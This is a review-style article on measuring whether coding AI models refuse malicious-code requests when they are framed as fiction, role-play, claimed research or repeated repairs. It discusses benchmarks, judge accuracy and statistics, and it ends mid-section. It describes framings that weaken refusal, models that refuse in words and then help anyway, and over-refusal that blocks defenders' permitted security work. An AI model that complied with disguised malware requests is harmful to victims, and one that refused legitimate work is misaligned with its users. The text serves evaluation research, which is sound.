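# How reliably code-writing AI models refuse harmful requests framed as fiction or made as repeated repairs

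## Refusal, narrative framing and repair requests

A coding model is a language model that people use to write, complete or repair code. Some coding models are made only for code, while others are general assistants that also write programs. A coding agent is a coding model that can also open files, run code, read the output and continue by itself. Models that can write almost any program can also write harmful ones, such as software that steals passwords, or ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that an attacker can demand payment for their return. Developers therefore train coding models to refuse requests for harmful programs, and researchers test how well the training works.

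The simplest test uses a plain request, which is a harmful request with no story, stated reason or earlier conversation. Real requests often include more context. A user may set the request in fiction, say it serves a good purpose, or paste in a half-working program and ask why it crashes. A model that refuses the plain request may still comply with these versions.

A refusal is a response that declines the harmful part of a request and supplies nothing that advances it. Compliance is a response that attempts the harmful request, whether or not the resulting code works. The refusal rate is the share of requests in a stated test set that a model refuses under stated conditions. A person, a fixed rule or another model must judge whether each response is a refusal or compliance.

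### How a coding model comes to refuse

A language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing and code. This does little to teach it to refuse requests. Developers add refusal afterwards, usually in two steps. They show the model examples of good responses, then score its own responses and adjust it towards the kind that score well. The scores can come from people who pick the better of two answers, or from a second model that applies a written policy.

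*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI does this. To make the examples, OpenAI attaches the relevant policy to a prompt that touches on safety and has a reasoning model (one that writes out its working before it answers) respond. A second model discards the unsafe responses. OpenAI then trains the new model on the original prompt paired with a remaining response, leaving out the policy, so that the model learns to follow the policy without seeing it. In the second step, each response receives a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, *h* × *s*. A clearly unsafe answer has an *s* of 0, so it gets no reward, however useful it would have been. A refusal that explains itself and offers a safe alternative can still get a high reward, because the helpfulness score counts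 that kind of help too. This method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, leaves room for partial answers, whereas its older method rewarded a model for refusing or complying correctly.

*PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) applies the same two-step pattern to a coding model. Its examples show the model working through a checklist of security rules before it answers. The scoring step then uses both harmful and ordinary tasks, including basic security questions to keep the model from learning to refuse anything that mentions security.

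These findings describe a tendency that has exceptions. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a written constitution that sets out the values it wants them to have, but warns that their outputs might not always follow it. Later training can also weaken refusal. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a weakened model may open with a refusal and then produce the harmful content anyway. A judge who reads only the first line would mistake such a response for a refusal.

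### Classifiers and action against accounts

Two further layers can stop a request, and to the user the result may look much like a refusal.

A classifier is a separate system, often another language model, that checks requests or answers for signs of misuse. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several running at once alongside the main conversation. If one detects a likely attempt to produce malware, Anthropic can add instructions that steer Claude's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer entirely. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* lists developing ransomware code among the uses that these safeguards block by default. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI has tried the softer measure of sending suspicious traffic for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to an older model with weaker security skills.

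The third layer acts on the account. Anthropic issues warnings and, in severe cases, closes accounts. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a customer whose traffic passes a suspicion threshold may temporarily lose access to the most capable security models, and requests then return an error code. The whole organisation can lose access if it has not given each user a separate identifier.

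Measurements of refusal need to separate these layers. An error code doesn't show that the model would have refused, and an answer from a substitute model is evidence only about the substitute. Strong classifiers can hide a model's poor refusals, and testing the model on its own can make a product look less safe than it is. In *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) count four outcomes separately: refusal by the model, limited help that holds back the operational part, full compliance, and a block by the provider. On their high-risk requests, one OpenAI model stood out for provider blocks and another for limited help, a difference that a single refusal rate would have hidden.

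### Stories, claimed purposes and repairs

A harmless thermostat program can illustrate the terms. Suppose it turns the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21. In the plain request, the user asks only for that program.

Narrative framing places a request inside a story, an invented world or a role the model is asked to play. For example, the user might describe a novel about a polar station and ask for the heating program that its engineer writes. The resulting code could be identical to the answer to the plain request. A claimed purpose is a user's statement that the request serves study, defence, authorised testing or evaluation. For example, the user might say that a thermostat program is for an evening class. This may well be true, but the model usually has no way to check.

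A repair request is a request to fix existing code, often with an error message attached. For example, a user pastes in a thermostat program and an error message about its missing settings file, and the model adds a few lines that create the file. The program might then find the file but stop at the next step because the temperature is in the wrong format, so the user pastes in the new error and asks again. Repeated rounds of running code, returning the error and asking for a fix make up a repair loop. A coding agent can go through this loop without the user, since it runs the program and reads the errors itself.

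"Narrative framing" and "repair request" describe the form of a prompt, not its purpose. A jailbreak prompt is one written to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. A story or a repair request can be used this way, but neither is an attack in itself.

### Why the setting might change the answer

A program's purpose is often unclear from its code. *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023), an early set of security tests from Meta, gives the example of a script that encrypts a home directory. The directory's owner might want one for privacy, but ransomware does much the same to other people's files. A model deciding whether to help must therefore rely on the words around the request, which the user chooses.

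The first hypothesis is therefore that a frame changes refusal by changing the evidence about the user's intent. Yuan and colleagues gave o3, an OpenAI model trained by the older method, two prompts that asked for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material. The model fully answered the prompt that read like an engineering exercise but refused the other, which was slightly more suggestive of harm. Neither prompt was a story or a request for code, so the example shows only that wording can determine whether a model refuses when the content stays the same. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells users that changing the wording does not change whether a request is allowed, but how closely a model follows that rule has to be measured.

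A fictional frame could also make a refusal more likely. According to Yuan and colleagues, OpenAI's policy has the model refuse to give even general information once the user expresses a clear intent to do harm. If a character in a story announces such an intent, the model might therefore refuse a request it would have answered without the story. Training a model on many fictional framings may also make it more likely to refuse requests that use them.

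In a repair request, the harmful purpose is in the existing code, and the new message asks only for a technical correction, perhaps to a file path or a misspelt variable. Read alone, that message is indistinguishable from ordinary debugging. If refusal training has mostly taught a model to recognise requests to create harmful software, the model may not recognise requests to repair it.

Some evidence suggests that models which refuse a harmful request in one form may not refuse it in another. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026), a review of thirteen sets of malicious-code prompts, compares requests for an explanation of something harmful with matched requests for a working program. Thirteen coding models refused almost all the requests for explanations but fewer of the requests for programs, and the gap ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points across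 models. These figures come from Young and Moody's own unpublished benchmark and concern new programs, so they apply to repairs only by analogy.

A repair loop adds the weight of the conversation. Each fix is small, and the model has already helped with the one before.

It is about as plausible that repeated repair requests make models refuse more often, because a pasted program can reveal its purpose more clearly than any one-sentence request, and a long conversation gives a model more information to judge by. Yang and colleagues put 75 security requests, ranging from benign to high-risk, to eight models. Compliance was 74.2% when they asked directly and 60.3% at the end of a scripted conversation that moved through explanation, feasibility and a limited demonstration, then closed with a report of failure. Without that report, compliance was 57.2%, so the failure message may have raised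 it slightly, but the difference varied when they repeated the test. This conversation is quite different from a request to repair malware, but the result is still a reason not to assume that persistence makes a model more likely to comply.

Fixing a harmful program is as much a form of help as writing one. A program that fails at its last step does no damage until someone fixes that step. Yuan and colleagues list troubleshooting among the kinds of assistance to be considered under OpenAI's policy when judging whether an answer would make harm materially easier.

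Testing any of these hypotheses requires making the same harmful request with and without the added setting. Older test sets often lack that comparison. Bhatt and colleagues built each prompt by joining an opening phrase to the name of an attack technique, and the opening phrases shown in their paper present the asker as a researcher, an analyst or a tester. Refusal rates from such prompts therefore reflect the claimed purpose as well as the request itself.

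### Insecure code is a separate question

Much writing on the "code security" of language models concerns a different failure, in which the model has no reason to refuse a request but writes insecure code. For example, an innocent user asks for a login page, and the model writes one with a flaw that lets strangers read the password database.

Young and Moody distinguish refusal evaluations from vulnerability evaluations. In a refusal evaluation, the model gets a malicious prompt and a judge checks whether it declined. In a vulnerability evaluation, the model gets an ordinary prompt and an audit checks its code for exploitable flaws. The two measure different behaviors, so a result from one can't substitute for a result from the other. Bhatt and colleagues ran both on models from 2023, which suggested insecure code in 30% of the coding tests and complied with a little over half of the requests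 for help with attacks.

The two aims can conflict. Liu and colleagues found during training that a model can learn to write no code, since an empty answer contains no vulnerabilities. They changed the scoring of secure-coding tasks to give secure code a reward of 1 and a refusal without code 0.8. A vulnerability score does not measure whether a model will comply with a harmful request framed as a story or made through repeated error messages.

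### Why refusing everything suspicious is no solution

A developer could train a model to refuse every request for a story that involves malicious software or for a repair to code that looks dangerous. The model would then refuse legitimate requests from novelists, game designers, teachers and, above all, programmers, who fix errors every day. Liu and colleagues write that too many of these false refusals are "unacceptable in coding assistance".

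Security work suffers most, because many of its requests are dual-use, meaning the answer could serve either defence or attack. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an old flaw in PHP, a programming language common on web servers. A model can explain the flaw, write an input that proves the flaw is real by crashing the program, or write an exploit that takes control of the server. Defenders need the explanation and often the crashing input. How much that input would help an attacker varies by flaw, so a rule that treats all such requests alike will be wrong for some of them.

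In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. Saebo and colleagues recount that leading models then refused to help Hugging Face with critical parts of its defence, and that the company turned to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In their own tests, five of seven closed models refused every risky request but also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones, while the three open-weight models rarely refused anything. Attackers can download open-weight models too, so blanket refusal by closed models may hinder defenders more than attackers.

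*OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a test that holds the task fixed while varying the stated intent, sets a more demanding standard: full help for a benign request, limited help for a dual-use one, and refusal for a malicious one. Meeting it depends on reading intent correctly, which a false story or claim would make harder. Developers have begun to verify users' claimed purposes. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, security professionals submit details of their identity and work, and those who qualify meet fewer blocks. Other users can still ask for code review or a patch to a known problem, though a classifier may interrupt them if they analyse malware. No comparable check exists for a novelist's plot or a programmer's error message, so the model must judge these from the conversation alone.

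## How a refusal is counted and how sure the count is

Researchers test whether a story or an error message changes how often a model refuses by comparing its refusal rates with and without it. For each rate, they choose requests, fix the model's version and settings, collect and label responses, and compute the rate with a margin of error. A mistake at any step can create a false difference between the two rates or hide a real one.

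### Choosing the requests

Existing test sets have little in common. For their review, Young and Moody searched five databases of research papers up to 6 May 2026 and followed up references. They found twelve public sets of prompts that test whether a coding model or coding agent refuses to produce malicious programs, and added a thirteenth after its lead author wrote to them. The sets range from 100 to 12,662 prompts. Some researchers wrote their prompts by hand, others generated them with a language model, and one team derived them partly from malicious programs on GitHub.

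Young and Moody conclude that refusal rates from different prompt sets are not comparable. They ran no tests for the review and argue only from what the sets contain, but the argument is strong. Some prompts ask for a working program, such as one that secretly records keystrokes, while others ask how such programs work. The program is ready to use, but someone given the explanation would still have to write the program. A refusal rate that combines both kinds of prompt therefore depends on the share of each in the set.

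Young and Moody built a bank of prompts sorted into requests for code and requests for knowledge. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (Young and Moody, 2026) describes the first version, which had 3,133 prompts from four test sets. *Code as a Weapon* (Young and Moody, 2026), a later paper, expands the bank to 6,675 prompts from eight sets. Five language models from different companies labelled each prompt, and a label needed at least three votes. They labelled 4,748 prompts as requests for code and 1,923 as requests for knowledge, and four prompts had no majority. No model had to answer the prompts, so the bank provides no refusal rate of its own.

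The sorting shows that the share of prompts asking for code varies widely between test sets. All 473 prompts in RMCBench, one of the earlier malicious-code test sets, ask for code. In the part of CySecBench that Young and Moody used, only 702 of 1,820 do, even though they had filtered it for prompts worded like requests for code. A model that refused 95% of requests for knowledge and 55% of requests for code would therefore score 55% on RMCBench and about 80% on that part of CySecBench.

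It is less certain how differently real models treat the two kinds. Young and Moody's comparison of thirteen coding models still appears to be unpublished, so other researchers can't check its matched prompts, judge or model versions. Separating the two kinds is sensible anyway, because researchers can add the results together later.

The bank also includes 1,377 prompts from Scam2Prompt, a test set of developer requests that state no harmful purpose. The danger is that the model will put a link to a scam website into the code. An honest user could send the same request, and refusing it would then be a false refusal. Researchers measuring refusal of harmful requests should score these prompts separately.

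### Fixing the model and collecting responses

Three of the five judges in the expanded prompt bank ran on a service that can replace the model behind a product name without notice. Young and Moody recorded the dates of their run, 11 to 19 May 2026, and warn that later runs may give different labels. The model under test can also change in this way. If a researcher sends the plain requests in May and the fictional versions in June, an update between the two could look like an effect of fiction. Sending both versions in random order over the same days avoids this.

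Refusal counts also depend on temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters into the choice of each next piece of text. At 0 a model gives nearly the same answer every time, which is why Young and Moody used that value for their judges. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), who introduced the MalwareBench test set in *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire*, ran their open models at 0.9, where a model may refuse a request on one run and comply on the next. They collected one response per prompt, which is enough to estimate an average over many prompts but shows little about any single prompt. A user who can try again may also be more likely to get the model to comply than a single-response rate suggests.

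Some requests never reach the model. One of the prompt bank's judges, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, returned an error for 123 prompts every time Young and Moody tried them, while harmless requests went through. They attribute the errors to a content filter run by the company that hosted the model. Of the 123 prompts, 115 came from a set of 520 in AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests. If gpt-oss-120b had been the model under test, a script that counted missing answers as refusals would have wrongly recorded 22% of that set as refused by the model.

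### Labelling the responses

The cheapest method searches each response for phrases such as "I can't help with that". It always gives the same response the same label, but it misses refusals worded differently and counts an apology followed by help as a refusal. Tian and colleagues saw weakened models apologize and then help. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of risks to children, has a category for a related failure, where a model explicitly declines and then volunteers content that still advances the harm.

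A phrase search could likewise count a warning above harmful code as a refusal. It could also miss a model that leaves out the harmful part without saying so. *Think Before You Code* (2026) describes a labelling scheme that records separately whether the code contains harmful content and whether the model gives a warning. The scheme concerns harmful language in places such as variable names and comments, not malware, but the separation is useful for both.

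The labelling method can change results a great deal. Young and Moody cite a study that used three methods to label whether models' written reasoning was faithful: a phrase search, a phrase search combined with a language model, and a language model alone. Applied to the same texts, the methods gave rates that differed by up to 30.6 percentage points. That figure may not carry over to refusals, but researchers use the same methods to label them.

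Many researchers now use a language model as the judge. In MalwareBench, the judge first decides whether the model refused and, if it did not, grades the response from 1 to 4. An incoherent or irrelevant response gets 1, a basic idea without code gets 2, detailed steps with brief, flawed code get 3, and a full description with code that does what the user asked gets 4. Li and colleagues had three experts label 300 responses, took the majority label for each as correct, and compared three possible judges against those labels.

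| Judge | Exact match with experts | Match when grades 1–2 and 3–4 are merged | Compliances labelled as refusals | Refusals labelled as compliances | Average refusal rate over all tested models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.67% | 80.33% | 7.33% | 3.00% | 45.05% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 53.00% | 67.33% | 24.67% | 1.33% | 63.20% |
| Llama 3.3 | 40.33% | 69.33% | 3.00% | 10.00% | 40.68% |

The figure of about 80% agreement for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, is lenient because a grade of 3 counts as a match for a 4. A refusal rate depends only on the first decision, whether a response is a refusal, and GPT-4o did better on that. It appears to have matched the experts on 269 of the 300 responses, labelling 22 compliances as refusals and 9 refusals as compliances. These counts treat the paper's false-negative and false-positive rates as shares of all 300 responses, because the two rates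 and the match rate add up to 100% for each judge. This reading also fits the last column, where the judge that labelled the most compliances as refusals gave the highest refusal rate.

The three judges read the same responses, yet their average refusal rates differ by more than 22 points. Much of that gap looks like correctable error. GPT-4o-mini, for example, misclassified 24.67% of the responses as refusals and 1.33% as compliances, so its refusal rate was about 23 points too high. Subtracting each judge's net error gives refusal rates of 40.7% for GPT-4o, 39.9% for GPT-4o-mini and 47.7% for Llama 3.3. This narrows the gap to about 8 points, provided the 300 responses resemble the rest.

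Refusal counts differ most between judges when responses make little sense. CodeGen-Multi, a small coding model with 350 million parameters, often produces irrelevant text. GPT-4o counted 42.95% of its responses as refusals, while GPT-4o-mini counted 81.19%. By GPT-4o-mini's count, CodeGen-Multi refused more often than any closed model in the test, including OpenAI's o1. The two judges' counts for o1 were much closer, at 76.08% and 79.20%. An irrelevant response neither declines a request nor attempts it, and counting it as a refusal can make an incompetent model look safe, so it needs its own label.

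Researchers check the other methods against human labels, which are slow and expensive to produce and not always consistent. Li and colleagues do not report how often their three experts agreed. In research on conversation safety that Young and Moody cite, GPT-4's labels correlated with the reference labels at 0.59, compared with 0.51 for the median human annotator. One person's opinion is therefore a weak standard. Several people need to label the same responses independently, using a written rule for difficult cases, such as a response that explains the idea without giving the code.

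A fourth method is to run the code. RedCode, a test set for coding agents, has agents work inside an isolated container, where scripts check whether the agent took a risky action. It also submits generated programs to VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malware. These checks give direct evidence of what the code can do, but not of whether the model refused. A model may try to write a harmful program and fail, and a scanner may miss a program that works. If a researcher counted only working malware, a less capable model would seem to refuse more often. JAWS-Bench, another test set for coding agents, avoids this problem by recording compliance separately from whether the code runs.

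### Agreement between judges

When two judges label the same items, some of their agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this. Let *Pₒ* be the share of items on which the judges agree, and *Pₑ* the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Then

κ = (*Pₒ* − *Pₑ*) / (1 − *Pₑ*).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to more than two judges. For the five judges of the expanded prompt bank, it was 0.767 (95% confidence interval 0.755 to 0.777), which is commonly described as "substantial" agreement. At least four of the five judges agreed on 95% of the prompts. Among sets with a real mixture of labels, the lowest kappa Young and Moody report was 0.664, on CySecBench, where code and knowledge are hardest to tell apart.

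Kappa behaves strangely when almost every item belongs to one category. Suppose two judges label 100 prompts and agree on "code" for 96. On two of the other four, only the first judge chooses "code", and on the remaining two only the second does. They agree 96% of the time. Each judge has used "code" for 98 prompts and "knowledge" for 2, so chance agreement is

*Pₑ* = 0.98² + 0.02² = 0.9608,

and kappa is

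κ = (0.96 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) ≈ −0.02.

Two judges who agree on 96 prompts out of 100 can still have a kappa slightly below zero, which means they agree slightly less often than expected by chance. This happened in four of the prompt bank's eight source sets, and nearly every prompt in those four asks for code. On the MalwareBench prompts, average agreement was 0.989 and kappa was −0.006. On RedCode, they were 0.850 and −0.081.

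Young and Moody recommend reporting raw agreement for such sets and treating kappa as uninformative. That is reasonable for confirming that nearly all the prompts ask for code, but it is less reassuring for refusals. If the labels in the example were "refusal" and "compliance" instead of "code" and "knowledge", the judges would never agree on a single compliance. Their 96% agreement would provide no evidence that they can recognise the rare compliances a safety test is meant to find. A better check would include enough known examples of both kinds and report separately how often a judge labels each kind correctly.

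A high kappa does not show that the labels are correct, because judges can make the same mistake. The panel with the highest kappa is also not always the best. When Young and Moody removed the judge that disagreed most with the others, a model from Nvidia, kappa rose to 0.832. But 183 prompts lost their original label, nearly all because the removed judge had been deciding difficult cases and the remaining four no longer produced a majority.

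Repeating the work with a different panel gives stronger support for the code and knowledge labels. The old and new panels gave the same label to 94.45% of the 3,133 prompts in both versions of the bank. Young and Moody replaced four of the five judges. They write that the panels have no judge in common, but both lists include Qwen3-Coder-Next, a coding model from Alibaba. The first paper also reports that the first panel reached a majority on every prompt, while the second reports 98 prompts without one. These problems hardly affect the main result. The lack of any comparison with human labels, which the authors acknowledge, is more serious.

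Young and Moody found that none of the thirteen test sets in their review reported an agreement statistic for its refusal labels. Some authors did the labelling alone, others relied on the source of a program or an automatic check, and others used a model or a fixed procedure. The review goes too far in claiming that no set has human labels for calibrating a judge. Its own entry on MalwareBench describes 300 labels by experts, and JailbreakBench, a general test set with a few malware prompts, provides 300 human judgments.

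Young and Moody propose using a panel of judge models from different companies and publishing Fleiss' kappa, a measure of how much the judges agree. They disclose that their own prompt bank uses this method. It would reveal disagreement between the models, but only a comparison with careful human labels can reveal an error that the models share.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

If researchers know how often a judge is wrong, they can correct the rate it reports. Let *s* be the share of compliances that the judge catches, *f* the share of refusals that it wrongly flags as compliances, and *c* the true compliance rate. The reported rate *r* combines the two kinds of flagged response:

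*r* = *s* × *c* + *f* × (1 − *c*), and therefore *c* = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

Take a judge that catches 85% of compliances and wrongly flags 3% of refusals. The first number is realistic: if half of MalwareBench's 300 expert-labelled responses were compliances, GPT-4o caught about 85% of them. Suppose this judge reports a compliance rate of 5%. The true rate is then

*c* = (0.05 − 0.03) / (0.85 − 0.03) ≈ 0.024,

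or about 2.4%. In 1,000 responses there would be about 24 compliances, of which the judge catches 21. It also flags 29 of the 976 refusals. More than half of the 50 responses it reports as compliances are really refusals, so anyone who wants to quote the 5% should read the flagged responses first.

The correction depends on how accurately the judge's error rates are known. If the 3% error rate came from 3 mistakes in 100 refusals, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%. At the lower end, the true compliance rate would be about 5%, and at the upper end, the judge's mistakes alone could account for every response it flagged. When compliance is rare, a few hundred more human-labelled refusals may improve the estimate more than thousands of new responses.

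When compliance is common, the same judge undercounts it instead, so a reported compliance rate of 50% corresponds to a true rate of about 57%. If the judge's error rates are the same with and without a story, the measured difference between the two conditions would be 82% of the true difference, and the errors would not create a difference where none exists.

Judge errors are a bigger problem for research on framing when their rates differ between framings. Suppose a model complies with 20% of requests in both forms, and the judge detects 85% of compliances after plain requests but only 60% when the code is inside a chapter of fiction. With 3% false alarms in both conditions, the measured compliance rates would be 19.4% for plain requests and 14.4% for stories. Fiction would appear to make the model safer even though the model's behavior was the same. Researchers should therefore check the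 judge separately on each kind of response, because an overall figure such as Li and colleagues' 80% cannot reveal this problem.

### How much a count can show

A perfect judge would still leave the uncertainty that comes from a limited number of responses. Suppose a model complies with none of 300 requests. If its true compliance rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no compliance in 300 independent trials would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

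*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

If a model refuses in all 300 trials, the upper 95% bound on its compliance rate is about 1%. At that rate, a product with millions of users could still comply with many harmful requests. If the judge catches only 85% of compliances, the bound rises to about 1.2%.

This bound assumes that the responses are independent. A researcher might get 300 responses by sending 30 requests ten times each. If the model always gives the same kind of answer to the same request, the repeats add no information, and the bound is the one for 30 trials, about 9.5%. Real tests usually fall between full independence and complete repetition. MalwareBench has 3,520 jailbreak prompts, but Li and colleagues made them by rewriting 320 basic requests in eleven ways. For a refusal rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 1.7 percentage points either way if all 3,520 prompts are treated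 as independent, and about 5.5 points if only the 320 basic requests are. Resampling whole families of related prompts would show where the real margin lies between these two figures.

These margins cover only random sampling error. The result may not hold for kinds of requests that the researchers didn't include, and prompts written by experts or generated by a model are not a random sample of what users send.

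A comparison of two settings can be more precise than either rate alone if every request appears in both. Suppose a model complies with 20 of 200 plain requests and 30 of the same 200 set in a story. If the two sets are treated as separate groups, the difference is 5 percentage points with a margin of error of about 6.5, so chance could easily explain it. But suppose matching the pairs shows that 12 requests changed from refusal to compliance and 2 changed the other way. The margin then falls to about 3.6 points, and chance is an unlikely explanation for the same difference. Readers can't do this calculation if a paper reports only the two totals.

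## Experiments with fiction and role-play

Two public test sets, RMCBench from 2024 and MalwareBench from 2025, contain both plain requests for malicious code and requests with added framing. Their results are out of date, since the newest models tested came out in early 2025. They still matter because little other work tests how framing affects models' responses to requests for malicious code.

### MalwareBench

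Li and colleagues had experts write MalwareBench's 320 basic requests and took the eleven ways of transforming them from earlier research on jailbreak prompts. According to their abstract, the 29 models they tested refused an average of 60.93% of the plain requests and 39.92% of the transformed ones.

The paper's tables show a much smaller fall in refusals. In them, the refusal rate for transformed requests is 49.65%, not 39.92%. The tables include refusal rates on plain requests for only twelve of the 29 models, so the two averages cover different groups of models. Those twelve refused 61.1% of the plain requests and 53.5% of the transformed ones, a fall of less than 8 percentage points.

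Even that figure depends on which model judges the responses. The 53.5% refusal rate for transformed requests is an average across three judge models, but every rate for plain requests is a whole multiple of 1/320, which suggests that a single judge labelled those responses. Li and colleagues do not name it. For the same twelve models, GPT-4o labelled 48.8% of responses to transformed requests as refusals, Llama 3.3 labelled 47.3% and GPT-4o-mini 64.4%. The transformations therefore lowered the refusal rate by 12 percentage points if GPT-4o labelled the plain responses, lowered it by 14 if Llama 3.3 did, or raised it by 3 if GPT-4o-mini did.

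The eleven transformations also have little in common. Some disguise the text, while others translate or rephrase it. Average refusal across the 29 models ranged from 31.92% for a transformation that replaces alarming words with neutral ones to 72.97% for another. Only one transformation places the request in an invented scenario, and the models refused 51.13% of those prompts on average. None has separate results for role-play.

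Twelve models have results for both the plain request and the invented scenario, so the two can be compared directly. The grades below use Li and colleagues' scale of 1 to 4, where 4 is the most complete. Each grade is a model's average score divided by the share of requests it answered, so it covers only responses that were not refusals.

| Model | Refusal, plain | Refusal, invented scenario | Grade of answers, plain | Grade of answers, invented scenario |
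|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.3% | 56.6% | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4o ("nosafe" version) | 68.4% | 41.0% | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 70.3% | 69.4% | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| Qwen-Coder-Turbo | 73.4% | 51.4% | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| CodeGen-Multi 350M | 65.6% | 73.5% | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 54.4% | 37.9% | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 53.8% | 63.3% | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| CodeLlama 70B | 89.7% | 79.4% | 3.8 | 1.8 |
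| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.3% | 21.9% | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| Mistral Large | 32.2% | 13.7% | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 69.7% | 100% | 4.0 | none answered |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.4% | 20.3% | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| All twelve | 61.1% | 52.4% | 3.7 | 3.0 |

Nine models refused less often in the invented scenario, and three refused more often. DeepSeek-R1's refusal rate changed the most, falling 34 points, while the rates for o1-preview and Llama 3.3 hardly changed.

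Two of the three rises deserve little weight. CodeGen-Multi's irrelevant answers make its refusal counts unreliable. DeepSeek-Coder-V2's rate was exactly 100%, so all three judges labelled all 320 responses as refusals, which looks more like a blocked or failed run than the model refusing 320 times. Without these two models, average refusal falls from 59.8% to 45.5%. The scenario prompt probably weakened refusal in most of these models, but uncertainty about the judge makes the size of the effect hard to estimate.

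### RMCBench

*RMCBench* (Chen, Ning and colleagues, 2024) tested eleven models on 282 text requests at three levels. The 80 explicit requests contain a word that marks the program as malicious, such as "virus". The 102 reworded requests describe what a program does without such a word. Each of the 100 jailbreak requests combines a reworded request with a jailbreak prompt from a public website. The test set also includes requests that start from existing code, and the models refused these even less often than the text requests.

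The models refused 60.80% of the explicit requests, 28.43% of the reworded ones and 36.18% of the reworded ones with a jailbreak prompt added. Chen and colleagues had intended the jailbreak requests to be the hardest to refuse, but on average the models refused them more often than the requests that were only reworded.

The 32-point gap between explicit and reworded requests suggests that models react to alarming words, but some of it could come from differences in the programs requested. Chen and colleagues wrote one pool of 182 requests and sorted them by whether they contained a word from a list of 83, rather than writing each request in both forms.

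The reworded and jailbreak levels are more closely matched, because the jailbreak requests reuse reworded ones. Six models refused the jailbreak version more often and five less often. With about 100 requests at each level, chance could easily explain five of the eleven changes. In the other six, refusal rose from 28% to 69% for Llama 3 8B, from 19% to 55% for CodeLlama 13B, from 44% to 76% for DeepSeek-Coder 7B and from 35% to 56% for GPT-4. It fell from 23% to 4% for ChatGPT-3.5 and from 70% to 52% for Llama 2 13B.

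Chen and colleagues point out that most of these jailbreak prompts were designed for ChatGPT-3.5, which would explain its steep fall. The rises may mean that other models had learned to treat familiar jailbreak wording as a warning sign. Neither result reveals much about fiction, because the paper does not separate prompts that tell a story or assign a role from other prompts.

No published study seems to have re-run either set's framed requests on the leading models of 2026. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (2026) reuses both sets but keeps only the plain requests. JAWS-Bench, which tests coding agents, similarly takes only the explicit and reworded requests from RMCBench. None of the thirteen test sets that Young and Moody describe has a condition that changes only the fictional frame, so no experiment appears to have isolated the effect of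 fiction on requests for code.

### Fiction against reality outside code

The closest substitute is *VirtualCrime* (2026), which describes a sandbox where models plan crimes in an invented setting. The researchers varied whether they told the model that a user would carry out its plans in the real world, and whether they told it that it was responsible for those plans. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused in 4.5% of runs with neither claim and in 73.2% with both, using the stronger version of the real-world claim. This large increase is consistent with fiction making models less likely to refuse, but the claim of responsibility may account for part of it.

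Six models from other developers never refused under any condition. The researchers also asked the models whether they found the reality claim credible. DeepSeek-R1 rated the stronger claim credible in 94.5% of runs, so a belief that the crime was fictional cannot explain why it never refused. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never believed the claim, so their results are little evidence of what they would do if they thought the crime was real.

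### Why fiction might change refusal

Researchers have proposed three compatible explanations for why a model might comply with a framed request after refusing the plain one.

One possible reason that fiction and role-play can weaken refusals is that training rewards both following instructions and refusing harmful requests, and these can conflict. A role or scenario gives the model more instructions to follow, which may outweigh its tendency to refuse. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) cites a 2023 paper by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt for this idea, called competing objectives.

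A second explanation is that safety training did not cover the form of the request. If nearly all the harmful examples in training were plain requests, a model might not learn to refuse the same request written as a screenplay. Chen and colleagues suggest something similar for code, since common safety datasets consist almost entirely of ordinary language, but they did not test the idea. *ASCII Attack* (2026) also argues that refusal training mainly fits plainly stated requests, but leaves a control condition written in ordinary prose for future work.

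The third explanation is that fiction can remove cues to harmful intent, since a story may never include the program's purpose. The low refusal rates for reworded requests in MalwareBench and RMCBench fit this explanation, but those requests were not framed as stories.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the loss of cues by looking inside the models. They took harmful requests from two general test sets and wrote a harmless counterpart for each, with the same topic and form. They then presented both versions plainly and inside four frames that gave the model a professional role, such as an analyst. Let **r** be the difference between the model's average internal state for harmful requests and for harmless ones when both are plain, and let **δ** be the same difference when both are framed. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, their score is

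ρ = ⟨**δ**, **r**⟩ / ‖**r**‖².

The numerator measures how far the framed difference points in the same direction as the plain one. A score near 1 means the frame left the difference between harmful and harmless requests largely intact, and a score near 0 means little of it remains in that direction.

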